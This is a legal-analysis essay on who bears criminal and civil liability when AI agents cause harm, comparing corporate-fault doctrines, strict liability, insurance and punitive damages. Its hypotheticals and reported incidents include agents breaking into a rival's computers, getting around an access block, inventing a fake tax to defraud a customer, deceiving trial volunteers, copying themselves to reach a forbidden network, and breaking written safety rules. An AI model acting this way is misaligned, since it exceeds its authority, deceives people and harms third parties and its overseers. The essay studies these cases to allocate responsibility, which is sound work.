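Modest fines for negligent officers seem justified where agents can endanger health or safety, even if the company is also punished. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that a company's conviction also damages its officers' careers and reputations. But when Congress strengthened the food and drug law in 1938, a House committee complained that some manufacturers treated criminal fines as a "license fee" for doing illegitimate business. A personal fine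 is harder to treat that way. Prison is much harder to justify unless the officer had ignored a warning.

### The broker's chief executive in Case B

The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not apply to the broker's chief executive today, because breaking into the rival's system is not a public welfare offense. The federal hacking statute requires intentional access, and prosecutors could not use the doctrine to make up for the executive's lack of intent.

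Suppose, however, that Congress made it a misdemeanor for a company's AI agent to enter another company's computers without permission, regardless of what anyone knew, and made responsible officers liable too. The chief executive of a small brokerage could hardly claim she was powerless to prevent an intrusion, since she could easily have cut off the agent's web access. The chief executive of a large one might say that she had left the agents to competent staff, which would be a reasonable answer after a first intrusion. But if she had received a report about an agent in the Chicago office, and the same team then let an agent in Dallas do the same thing, she would be in the same position as Park after the Philadelphia letter. She would be guilty of failing to prevent an intrusion, which is a lesser wrong than hacking and a more accurate description of what she did.

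In Delaware, the chief executive's duty would cover the agents because it covers the whole company. If the chief executive had received no warning, a shareholder would have to show that she had made no good faith effort to learn what the agents were doing. A court might well consider the agents' conduct mission critical if they handled most of the firm's bookings. If the chief executive had been warned, the shareholder could argue that she had consciously ignored the warning. Either way, the damages would go to the brokerage, and the rival would benefit only if the brokerage could not otherwise afford to compensate it. If the chief executive owned all the shares, there would be no other shareholder to sue her.

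The British regime would suit the case best, but it covers financial firms, not freight brokers. If a bank's agent had copied a competitor's rates this way and the intrusion had broken a regulatory requirement, regulators could ask what the responsible manager had done to limit the agent's access. They would not need to show that anyone at the bank intended the intrusion.

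## Organizational fault

Prosecutors can charge a company instead of the people who run it, but the law usually treats the company as guilty only if somebody inside it committed the crime. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis predicted that this approach would fail as software took over decisions such as which loans to approve, what prices to charge and when to trade shares. If a bank's trader buys shares on inside information, the law treats the trader's knowledge as the bank's, but if a trading algorithm uses the same information, there may be nobody whose knowledge the law can attribute to the bank.

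A programmer's fault is rarely enough to make a company guilty of a serious crime. If an employee deliberately designs software to break the law, the company is guilty in the ordinary way, but usually no employee has done so. A careless programmer can make the company guilty only of crimes that require no more than negligence or recklessness, and many of the most serious corporate offenses require purpose or knowledge. Diamantis expects this lower liability to tempt companies to automate before they have tested the software properly.

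In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a street in Arizona. Diamantis notes that the offense Uber might have committed required driving with "reckless disregard for the safety of persons", and nobody was driving in the usual sense. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the software. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Diamantis would treat Uber itself as the driver, because it controlled the software and sought to benefit from it. Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove that Uber drove recklessly.

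### Guilt through an employee

American federal courts apply a version of respondeat superior in criminal cases. In the leading case, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the railroad's managers had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers, which a federal statute prohibited. The Supreme Court upheld the railroad's conviction, reasoning that a company could be guilty because of the knowledge and intent of the agents it had trusted to act for it. Courts have since applied the rule to employees of any rank who act within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed its instructions.

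Under the identification doctrine, English courts traditionally attributed to a company only the state of mind of the few senior people who are its "directing mind and will", such as the board or the managing director. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defense if it had taken reasonable precautions and the offense was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person, because someone who ran one shop among hundreds was too junior to count as Tesco itself.

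Bant's *Catching the corporate conscience* quotes the legal scholar James Gobert's complaint that the doctrine works best where it is least needed. The owner of a small firm probably knew about its crimes, but crimes in a large company tend to happen well below the board. After the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, prosecutors charged traders at Barclays but concluded that they could not charge the bank because they lacked evidence against anyone senior enough. Parliament relaxed the rule in 2023, making companies liable for economic crimes committed by a wider group of senior managers, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill receives Royal Assent* (2023). A bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending this to other crimes, but both changes still require that a manager committed a crime.

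*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) added the idea of collective knowledge. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller checks at once. The bank was required to report these withdrawals but did not. It argued that the employees who handled them did not know of the reporting duty. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one knew of the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not benefit from doing so.

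Collective knowledge could help the rival in Case B somewhat. One employee of the broker may know that the rival keeps its rates private, and another may know that the agent can run code on other companies' websites. But if no employee intended to break in, combining what they know does not create that intention. Bant rejects collective knowledge as a model, and an Australian judge strongly criticized it in 2016.

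### A ferry with its doors open

Organizational fault is fault in how an organization is run, for example in its systems, policies or culture. Lawyers developed the idea partly because of disasters in which management was plainly bad but no senior person was guilty of a crime.

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Managers ashore had dismissed captains' requests for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial in 1990 because the identification doctrine required them to prove a case against a senior individual, and they could not.

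The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed this requirement in the United Kingdom. An organization is guilty if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior managers ran the activities must have been a substantial element in the breach. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organization encouraged safety failures or led people to tolerate them.

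The Act does not require that any person committed an offense, so it can apply unchanged to harm done by software. Suppose a company lets an AI agent control the ventilation in a chemical store to reduce its energy bill, and the agent turns off the fans while a worker is inside. If senior managers gave the agent this power with no alarm and no manual override, a jury could convict the company without deciding whether the agent did anything wrong.

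The Act covers only deaths, and the requirement about senior managers still makes large companies harder to convict than small ones. The first company convicted under it, in 2011, was a small geotechnical firm, after an unsupported pit collapsed and killed one of its geologists.

### Unidentified offenders in Switzerland and Italy

Under Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a company is criminally liable for a serious offense committed in the course of its business if its poor organization makes it impossible to attribute the offense to a particular person. The court can fine the company up to 5 million francs. For certain offenses, including bribery and money laundering, the company is liable if it failed to take all reasonable measures to prevent the offense, even when prosecutors can identify the offender.

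A human offense is still necessary. In 2005 PostFinance, the financial arm of the Swiss post office, let a customer withdraw about 4.6 million francs in cash without properly checking where the money came from. Despite these weak controls, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld PostFinance's acquittal in 2016, because prosecutors had not proved that anyone there had committed money laundering, including the mental element.

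When a broker's AI agent breaks into a rival's system, the broker cannot say which employee did it because none did. The intrusion may look like the kind of anonymous crime that Article 102 was meant for, but those crimes are committed by a person who cannot be identified.

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes a company liable for listed crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest or to its advantage. The list includes unauthorized access to a computer system, so it covers the kind of act in Case B. The liability is formally administrative, although criminal courts decide it. A company can defend itself by showing that it had adopted and effectively operated a system of controls (a "model") suited to preventing such crimes and supervised by an independent body. If a senior manager committed the crime, the company must also show that the manager fraudulently evaded the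 controls.

Under Article 8 of the decree, a company remains liable even if prosecutors cannot identify the offender, or if the offender lacked the mental capacity for criminal responsibility. Software is not comparable to an offender who lacks capacity, because such a person can still intend the act. Buchan and Tsagourias's comparison of autonomous weapons with mentally impaired soldiers fails for the same reason. The decree also assumes that a human being committed the crime.

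### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's Criminal Code comes closer to removing the need for a guilty individual. If a federal crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors can prove that the company had it by showing a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the law. The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or in the relevant part of it. Prosecutors can also rely on the company's failure to create a culture that required compliance. If the crime requires only negligence, the court can judge the company's conduct as a whole, even if no single employee was negligent.

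The Code therefore does not require any individual to have a guilty mind. It does require a human act, because an employee, agent or officer must carry out the physical part of the crime within the scope of their job or authority, and an AI agent does not count as any of these.

Prosecutors could instead argue that the employee who gave the broker's agent its goal and tools caused the unauthorized access. The Code's computer offenses treat a person as causing such access if that person's conduct substantially contributes to it, as the employee's arguably did, though unintentionally. The broker's culture could then supply the missing mental element. This is probably the strongest existing route to convicting the company in Case B, but it depends on a series of interpretations that no court has tested.

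### Failing to prevent an offense

The UK has also created offenses of failing to prevent someone else's crime. Latham & Watkins' *Comparison of UK “Failure to Prevent” Offences* (2024) lists bribery (under a 2010 statute), the facilitation of tax evasion (under a 2017 statute) and fraud. The first two apply to companies of every size, but the fraud offense applies only to large organizations. It came into force on September 1, 2025, according to EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud*.

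Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organization commits an offence if a person associated with it commits a fraud intending to benefit it or its clients. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organization. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Prosecutors need not show that directors knew about the fraud. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

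These offenses combine vicarious liability with a defense based on organizational fault, which addresses the usual complaint about the American rule, that one dishonest employee can make a careful company guilty. But the quality of a company's procedures matters only if someone else has committed a crime. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains that prosecutors need not charge the associated person but must prove that person's fraud to the criminal standard. Bant makes the same point about failure-to-prevent offenses generally and concludes that they still face the problem of responsibility spread across many people.

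### When the associated person is software

Suppose a large freight broker tells an AI agent to increase its profit margins, and the agent emails a customer that a new port tax has added £400 to the bill. The tax does not exist, but the customer pays. If an employee had sent that email knowing it was false, the employee would have committed fraud by false representation, and the broker would have needed to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

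If the agent acted alone, the prosecution fails because section 199 requires a "person". In English statutes, that word normally includes companies but not software. The associated person must also have committed fraud and intended to benefit the organization. Fraud requires dishonesty and knowledge that the statement was or might be untrue.

A court could perhaps stretch the word "person", but it would still have to find dishonesty. English courts first establish what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then consider whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes letting courts infer intent from an agent's conduct. According to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), Gervais and Nay's factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional include how far the system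 went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, and whether its designers meant users to trust it. The broker's agent might well satisfy them. But English judges rarely extend a criminal statute by analogy, and this extension would affect every offense of dishonesty.

The developer, a legal person that may run the agent for the broker as a service, is a more natural candidate for an associated person. But the developer would need to have committed fraud itself, and it was not dishonest if it knew nothing about the email.

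The offense works better when an employee approves what the software produces. In WilmerHale's scenario, a listed company uses AI to draft an announcement to investors. The draft states that a project still under negotiation has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows this is false but approves the draft without qualification, hoping to raise the share price and assuming he can blame any error on the system. The fact that the software introduced the error would be largely irrelevant. If a jury found the director dishonest, the company would have to defend its procedures.

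WilmerHale thinks AI may make dishonesty easier to prove. Prompts are written records, and evidence that a company trained its staff on the limits of AI undermines an employee's claim to have trusted the draft. The firm also cites behavioral research that found people act more dishonestly when they delegate to AI, especially if they can give it a broad goal. An employee who would never write a false statement may ask the software for a "positive investor update" and approve whatever it produces.

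A company can therefore reduce its risk of conviction under this offense by removing human review, even though this makes its controls worse. An employee who approves the port tax email might commit the fraud for which the company is liable, but if the agent sends its emails without review, nobody can commit that fraud. Parliament could correct this by extending the offense to acts of software that would be fraud if an employee with the same information had done them. Companies with reasonable procedures would still have a defense, so the change would punish poor organization rather than the use of AI.

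### Reading intent from a company's systems

Bant proposes a more general solution, called "systems intentionality". A company has no natural mind or memory, and its staff come and go, so it has to act through systems such as sales scripts, approval processes and software. Bant argues that these systems are the company's intention, not just evidence of it, and that a court can find this intention by studying what the systems are designed to do, without examining any employee's state of mind.

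Bant compares such a system to a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake and must know what flour and eggs are, even if a programmable food processor does some of the steps. If the result is pancakes, it may be a mistake the first time, but a cook who follows the same steps every day and sells the results intends to make pancakes, whatever the recipe is called.

A company that runs a system therefore intends the system's conduct. It intends a particular *result* if the system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does. It is reckless if it unreasonably continues despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm that it makes no effort to correct. In one Australian case, National Exchange wrote to shareholders offering to buy their shares for far less than they were worth. It disclosed the true range of values on the second page, but 257 people accepted.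 The scheme could make a profit only if some recipients were too inexperienced to notice. Bant concludes that the company must have known some recipients would be that inexperienced, even though it knew nothing about any individual.

The theory also applies to software. Between 2015 and 2019, companies in the AMP financial group used software that automatically charged dead clients for life insurance and financial advice. Australian bank executives had blamed similar charges on administrative errors or poor systems, but Bant does not accept that explanation for AMP. The software worked as designed, taking fees indefinitely, and AMP had no effective process for stopping it when a client died, although a life insurer knows that clients die. AMP also kept charging after it learned of the problem, and Bant considers the inference irresistible that from then on it intended to take the money.

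On prosecutors' advice, the Australian regulator dropped a criminal case over AMP's fees, so the theory has not been tested where a conviction depended on it. It has still had some influence. A public inquiry into Melbourne's Crown casino used it alongside the concept of corporate culture.

Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies a different idea, the extended mind thesis from philosophy, to companies and the algorithms they use. The thesis holds that a mind can include things outside the brain that help a person think, such as a calculator. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes Diamantis's conclusion that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. The aim is again to treat software like employees, this time when determining a company's state of mind. *Operationalising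 Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to make the idea usable in court by developing formal measures of what a company with generative AI systems knows.

The two theories can lead to different conclusions about the same event. Bant studies the system that the company adopted and how that system usually behaves, so an isolated act by software may reveal little about the company's state of mind. Diamantis would attribute the software's decision to the company if the same behavior by an employee would have given the company the relevant state of mind. Diamantis's approach is much better at preventing companies from escaping liability through automation, but it is also harsher, because a company that took every precaution could be guilty of a deliberate crime.

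Parity between AI agents and employees would be harsher on companies in some countries than in others. American courts already convict careful companies for the crimes of junior employees, so parity would apply the same harsh rule to software. In England, a junior employee's intent does not usually count as the company's, so parity would leave most companies innocent whether they used clerks or software.

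### Proof, paper and fines

The first practical weakness of organizational fault is that it is hard to prove. Bant reports that Australia's culture rule has strongly influenced how companies and regulators behave but has largely failed to produce convictions. It is unclear what evidence proves a culture, and it is hard to infer a specific mental state from a general attitude. A brokerage where everyone boasts about cutting corners does not necessarily know that its software is inside a rival's computer. The Law Commission of England and Wales considered the Australian rule and rejected it in 2022.

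A company's systems are easier to prove than its attitudes. In Australian cases about unfair selling, courts have relied on training materials, sales scripts, bonus schemes and the way companies handled complaints. An AI agent should leave better evidence than most human systems do, because its instructions, permissions and past actions are usually in writing. A court can read the goal the broker set for the agent and see which tools the broker connected to it.

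Another weakness is that a company can comply only on paper. In criminal cases that ended in 2015, ten employees of A4E, a British company that ran a government employment scheme, pleaded guilty or were convicted after submitting false documents to support 167 claims. The judge called the fraud systemic. The chief executive replied that the company had a zero-tolerance policy toward fraud. Bant argues that a written policy may misrepresent what a company values, and that courts should examine what the company actually does.

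The danger is greater with defenses that reward procedures, such as those in Italy and the UK, because companies can buy a compliance manual without changing how they work. Companies that use AI agents face a similar temptation to rely on written rules. PocketOS had given its coding agent written safety rules, and the agent broke them. A court should give such rules little weight as a prevention procedure unless the company also limited what the agent could do.

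The oldest objection is that fines punish the wrong people. Mukherjee and Chang refer to a long debate about whether financial penalties can punish or deter an organization, which cannot be imprisoned. Shareholders bear the cost, although most had no part in the crime, and employees or customers may bear some of it too. A fine large enough to matter to a company may also put it out of business.

But shareholders profit when a company saves money by supervising its agents badly, and they can replace the directors. The objection also applies only to fines. British courts can order a company convicted of corporate manslaughter to correct the failures that led to the death and to publicize its conviction, and Italian courts can ban a company from certain activities. Ordering the broker to remove its agent's web access, and to prove that it had done so, would address the fault more directly than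 a fine.

Prosecuting the company can also be fairer to its employees. Bant warns that when prosecutors can't hold a company liable, they may turn to middle-ranking staff who were doing what everyone around them did. Vasquez may still be to blame, but Uber designed a job that made inattention likely, since she had to watch software that usually drove without her help.

### Case B before and after a warning

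The table shows the likely result under each rule in two versions of the case, assuming the local offense requires intentional and knowingly unauthorized access. In the first, the agent's entry into the rival's system was the first incident of its kind at the broker. In the second, the agent had entered another competitor's system a month earlier, an employee had reported it to management, and the broker had left the agent running with the same goal and access. The UK manslaughter and fraud offenses do not apply in either version, because nobody died and computer intrusion is not a listed fraud offense.

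| Rule or theory | First intrusion | Intrusion after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| US respondeat superior | Not guilty, because no employee intended the access | Guilty if an employee ran the agent expecting it to break in |
| English identification doctrine | Not guilty | Guilty only if a director or someone of similar rank expected the break-in |
| Swiss Article 102 | Not guilty, because nobody committed an offense | Guilty if somebody did so knowingly and poor organization hides who it was |
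| Italian Decree 231 | Not liable, because nobody committed an offense | Liable if somebody did so knowingly for the broker's benefit, unless its controls were adequate |
| Australian corporate culture | Guilty only if the entry counts as an employee's act and the culture led to it | Guilty if the entry counts as an employee's act, since the broker tolerated the risk |
| Extended corporate mind | Guilty if the same act by a clerk would make the broker guilty | Same result, with stronger evidence of knowledge |
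| Systems intentionality | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty, depending on how often the agent breaks in |

The first intrusion shows the main difference between the theories. An American court that followed Diamantis would convict the broker, because the broker would be guilty if a clerk had broken in to save it money. A court that followed Bant would probably acquit. The broker intended to run an agent that looks for cheap freight, and a single break-in among thousands of searches would not be the system's usual result. The broker may have been reckless if it gave the agent tools for running code and no limits on where to use them, but recklessness is not enough for an offense that requires intent.

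The warning can change the broker's position under every rule, but it does not do so automatically. AMP's software was certain to charge dead clients eventually, whereas the broker knows only that its agent might break in again. If the agent enters a competitor's system whenever it cannot find the rates in public, the broker is operating a system for breaking into competitors' computers, and a court could find that it intends the break-ins. If the agent has done so twice in a year, the broker has knowingly taken a risk. Most hacking statutes do not cover knowing risk-taking, so legislatures have a reason to create a lesser offense of continuing to run such a system after a warning.

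The broker's response to the report also matters. If the broker cut off the agent's access to other companies' systems and the agent got around the block, the second break-in would be hard to describe as the broker's intention under Bant's theory. If the broker only added an instruction not to hack anyone, the court would have to decide whether that was a real control. The worst case is a broker that did nothing and kept using the copied rates. Its managers might each say they had assumed someone else was dealing with the report, and under the American rule that might be enough to protect the company. Under systems intentionality, the same excuse would count against the broker, because a company that receives such a report and has no process for acting on it has chosen to run its agents without one.

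## Strict liability and deployers who cannot pay

Suppose the broker did everything a careful company should, including testing the agent, limiting its access and acting on every warning, but the agent still found a way into the rival's system. The broker was not negligent, and a court would find no fault in how it organized its business. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so the broker would still have to pay. The rival would also avoid the main obstacle to vicarious liability, which is showing that the software committed a wrong.

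### Dynamite and tigers

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Under the usual test, these are uncommon activities that create a large risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. If flying rubble hits a passing car, the blasting company is liable, however carefully it laid the dynamite. The rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a pedestrian who trips over the company's toolbox has to prove negligence.

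Similar rules apply to animals. The owner of a pet tiger is liable if it bites a neighbor, even if the cage was sound. The owner of a dog is traditionally strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was dangerous. Like an animal, an AI agent acts on its own and owes no legal duties, but both rules mainly concern physical harm. An agent that has already broken into one company's system is rather like a dog that has already bitten someone, but the dog rule would not help the rival after a first intrusion.

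The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that courts should treat the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as abnormally dangerous. Developers do not fully understand these systems, so they can follow every known best practice and still release something harmful. Precautions also fail in ordinary use. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorized purchases (Haykel, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, 2025).

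Courts may not accept the comparison with dynamite. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. His prediction seems even more likely to hold for a freight broker, because software that arranges transport is no longer uncommon and the rival in Case B suffered no physical harm. A legislature would probably have to create the rule, and the best argument for it is economic.

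### When a careful deployer should not deploy

Suppose the broker's agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million harm, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year. Monitoring the agent would cost the broker $100,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5 percent and the expected harm to $50,000. The agent earns the broker $120,000 a year before any of these costs.

The table shows what each choice is worth per year, assuming that victims always sue and recover their full loss, up to whatever the broker owns.

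| Choice | Society | Broker under negligence | Broker under strict liability | Broker with $2 million under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent without monitoring | −$80,000 | −$80,000 | −$80,000 | +$80,000 |
| Agent with monitoring | −$30,000 | +$20,000 | −$30,000 | +$10,000 |

Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Monitoring costs $100,000 and prevents $150,000 of expected harm, so a broker that skips it is negligent and can expect to pay $200,000 in damages. A broker that monitors owes nothing even if an accident happens. It keeps $20,000 a year, so it deploys the agent and monitors it.

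Victims still bear $50,000 a year in expected harm for which no one has to compensate them. Counting that harm, the agent costs $150,000 a year and earns $120,000, so society loses $30,000 a year. Negligence law made the broker careful, but it did not make the broker count the remaining harm when deciding whether to run the agent.

Strict liability adds the remaining $50,000 to the broker's costs. The broker would lose $30,000 a year with monitoring and $80,000 without it, so it would not deploy the agent. If the agent earned $180,000 instead, the broker would deploy and monitor it under either rule, and strict liability would only move the $50,000 from the victims to the broker.

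Economists call this a difference in activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity people do rather than how carefully they do it. Lior made the same point about a broker whose agent handles 10,000 bookings a day. Weil illustrates it with a driver who hits someone. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle.

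A court could in theory find the decision to deploy negligent, as the UK taskforce suggested, but here it would have to know what the agent earned and how much risk remained after monitoring. The broker can estimate both much better, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so without a judge checking its figures.

### A broker with $2 million

The argument changes if the broker has only $2 million in assets. It cannot lose more than that, so a 2 percent annual chance of a $10 million harm costs it an expected $40,000 a year instead of $200,000. Monitoring would cost $100,000 and save the broker only $30,000 in expected damages, so it runs the agent without monitoring and expects to clear $80,000. Victims bear an expected $160,000 a year in uncompensated losses, and society as a whole loses an expected $80,000.

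The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe, so damages beyond its assets do not deter it. Strict liability does no better than negligence here, because the small broker would skip monitoring and risk a lawsuit under either rule. On these figures, a broker with less than $6 million would run the agent unmonitored, and a broker with more would not run it at all. Strict liability therefore leaves the agent in use only at firms that could not compensate victims.

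Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, as it is for drivers. If the law required every deployer to carry $10 million of liability cover, an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $200,000 a year for an unmonitored agent and $50,000 for a monitored one. The small broker would then face the same costs as a rich one and would not deploy the agent. Victims of agents that are still worth deploying could collect from the insurer.

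This depends on the insurer being able to check whether the broker monitors the agent. The agent that earns $180,000 is worth running if it is monitored, but a broker with full cover has little reason to spend $100,000 on monitoring, a problem known as moral hazard. An insurer that cannot check therefore has to assume that the broker does not monitor. It charges $200,000, which is more than the agent earns, and the broker gives up an agent that would have left society $30,000 better off. Yao makes the related point that insurance settles who pays but weakens the incentive for care unless liability depends on checks built into the system. Agents do at least keep logs, which an insurer can inspect more easily than it can watch a driver.

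A compensation fund would also pay victims when no one else can. Haykel calls no-fault schemes of this kind a "net", because they bring relief quickly without a dispute over blame. But a fund that charged every deployer the same levy would give the small broker no reason to monitor.

### How insurers treated AI agents in 2025 and 2026

A duty to insure is useful only if insurers sell the cover. Until recently they covered AI by default because ordinary business policies did not mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". In December 2025 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reported that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far.

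By then several large insurers were trying to change this. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim arising from the use of AI in any form.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers build on, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury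 and damage from a company's products and finished work. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. This definition would almost certainly include an agent built on a language model.

State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests, according to an April 2026 report in *The Information* cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that insurance has become the main practical regulator of AI in American business, and that insurers are regulating by withdrawing coverage. It argues that for many companies, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited.

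That is probably true of companies with a lot to lose. A broker with $2 million can do without insurance much more easily, since most of the risk falls on other people. Without a duty to insure, withdrawal could therefore leave agents with the firms least able to pay for their mistakes.

Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep the risk. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying existing wording instead of adding exclusions. The insurer QBE said that if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses stay within a cyber policy. But these policies are usually written for a security event, such as a hack or theft by an employee, and an agent can cause a loss using access that the company deliberately gave it. If an agent works as designed and makes an expensive decision, some insurers may not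 treat it as a cyber event.

Insurance coverage would therefore differ across the broker's three cases. Case C, the data leak, looks most like the incidents that cyber policies cover. The spoiled food in Case A is property damage, which a general liability policy would no longer cover if it included the broadest of the new exclusions. Coverage is least certain in Case B. The rival's loss is purely financial, so a general policy might not cover it even without an exclusion, and a cyber policy may not be written for intrusions by the insured company's own software.

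Insurers have reason to be cautious because they have few past claims from which to calculate a price, and because the claims may all arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 brokers, each with a 2 percent annual chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 20 claims a year, or $200 million, and set its prices accordingly. If all 1,000 brokers use the same model and a single flaw triggers every loss at once, it faces a 2 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The average annual loss is still $200 million, but few insurers could survive a year in which they owed $10 billion. Lyons describes a factory where one badly adjusted AI vision system passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices.

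Companies that want explicit cover can turn to a separate, growing market. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Munich Re and startups such as Armilla and Corgi now sell standalone AI liability policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The broker in our example could probably buy its $10 million of cover there, but the premium might well make the agent too expensive to use.

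### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Even the richest AI developer would be judgment-proof in a large enough catastrophe. A system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance, and any further harm would make no difference to the company's finances. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind, for which compensation would not be feasible.

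Weil proposes to collect the money before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. Suppose a drug company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit volunteers, so it secretly manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. They can sue for their injuries, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same tendency might do something far worse. Weil would make the company pay for risking that catastrophe as well as for the injuries.

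*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much in damages as they expect to cause in harm. This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $1 billion. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe costing up to $1 trillion, but if only ten occur, the limit is $10 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve powerful systems before release, as they do with drugs.

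A further problem, which Weil concedes in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, is that a company might work hard to eliminate the small, embarrassing harms that lead to lawsuits while barely reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil proposes higher damages for the kinds of small harm that are hard to prevent without also reducing the catastrophic risk. A court would then need to know how closely the small harms and the catastrophic risk are connected, how likely a catastrophe was, and how much harm it would have done. It seems optimistic to expect juries to work this out.

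American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages ten or more times as large as the compensation. An award based on a risk to millions of people could far exceed that limit.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* instead favors capped strict liability for developers in a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear plant operators since 1957. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, and that a cap does little to prevent catastrophes because the company can still ignore any damage above it.

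### A company for every agent

Rich companies could become judgment-proof too if the law let them put each agent in its own small legal entity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose such entities, mainly to help identify which agent caused a harm. In their example, a person lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognizes the one that authorized the connection.

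Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but AI agents would run it. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are. Each act in the A-corp's name would carry a digital certificate, and the managing agent could give its helpers narrower credentials, such as permission to spend up to $100. Any act under a valid certificate would be the A-corp's own, so it could not argue that one of its agents had acted outside the scope of its work.

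This is less radical than making software a person, an idea the European Parliament raised in 2017 when it suggested a status of "electronic persons", because the legal person would be the company, not the agent. An A-corp would still supply what vicarious liability lacks, a legal person that can owe duties, commit a tort and pay damages.

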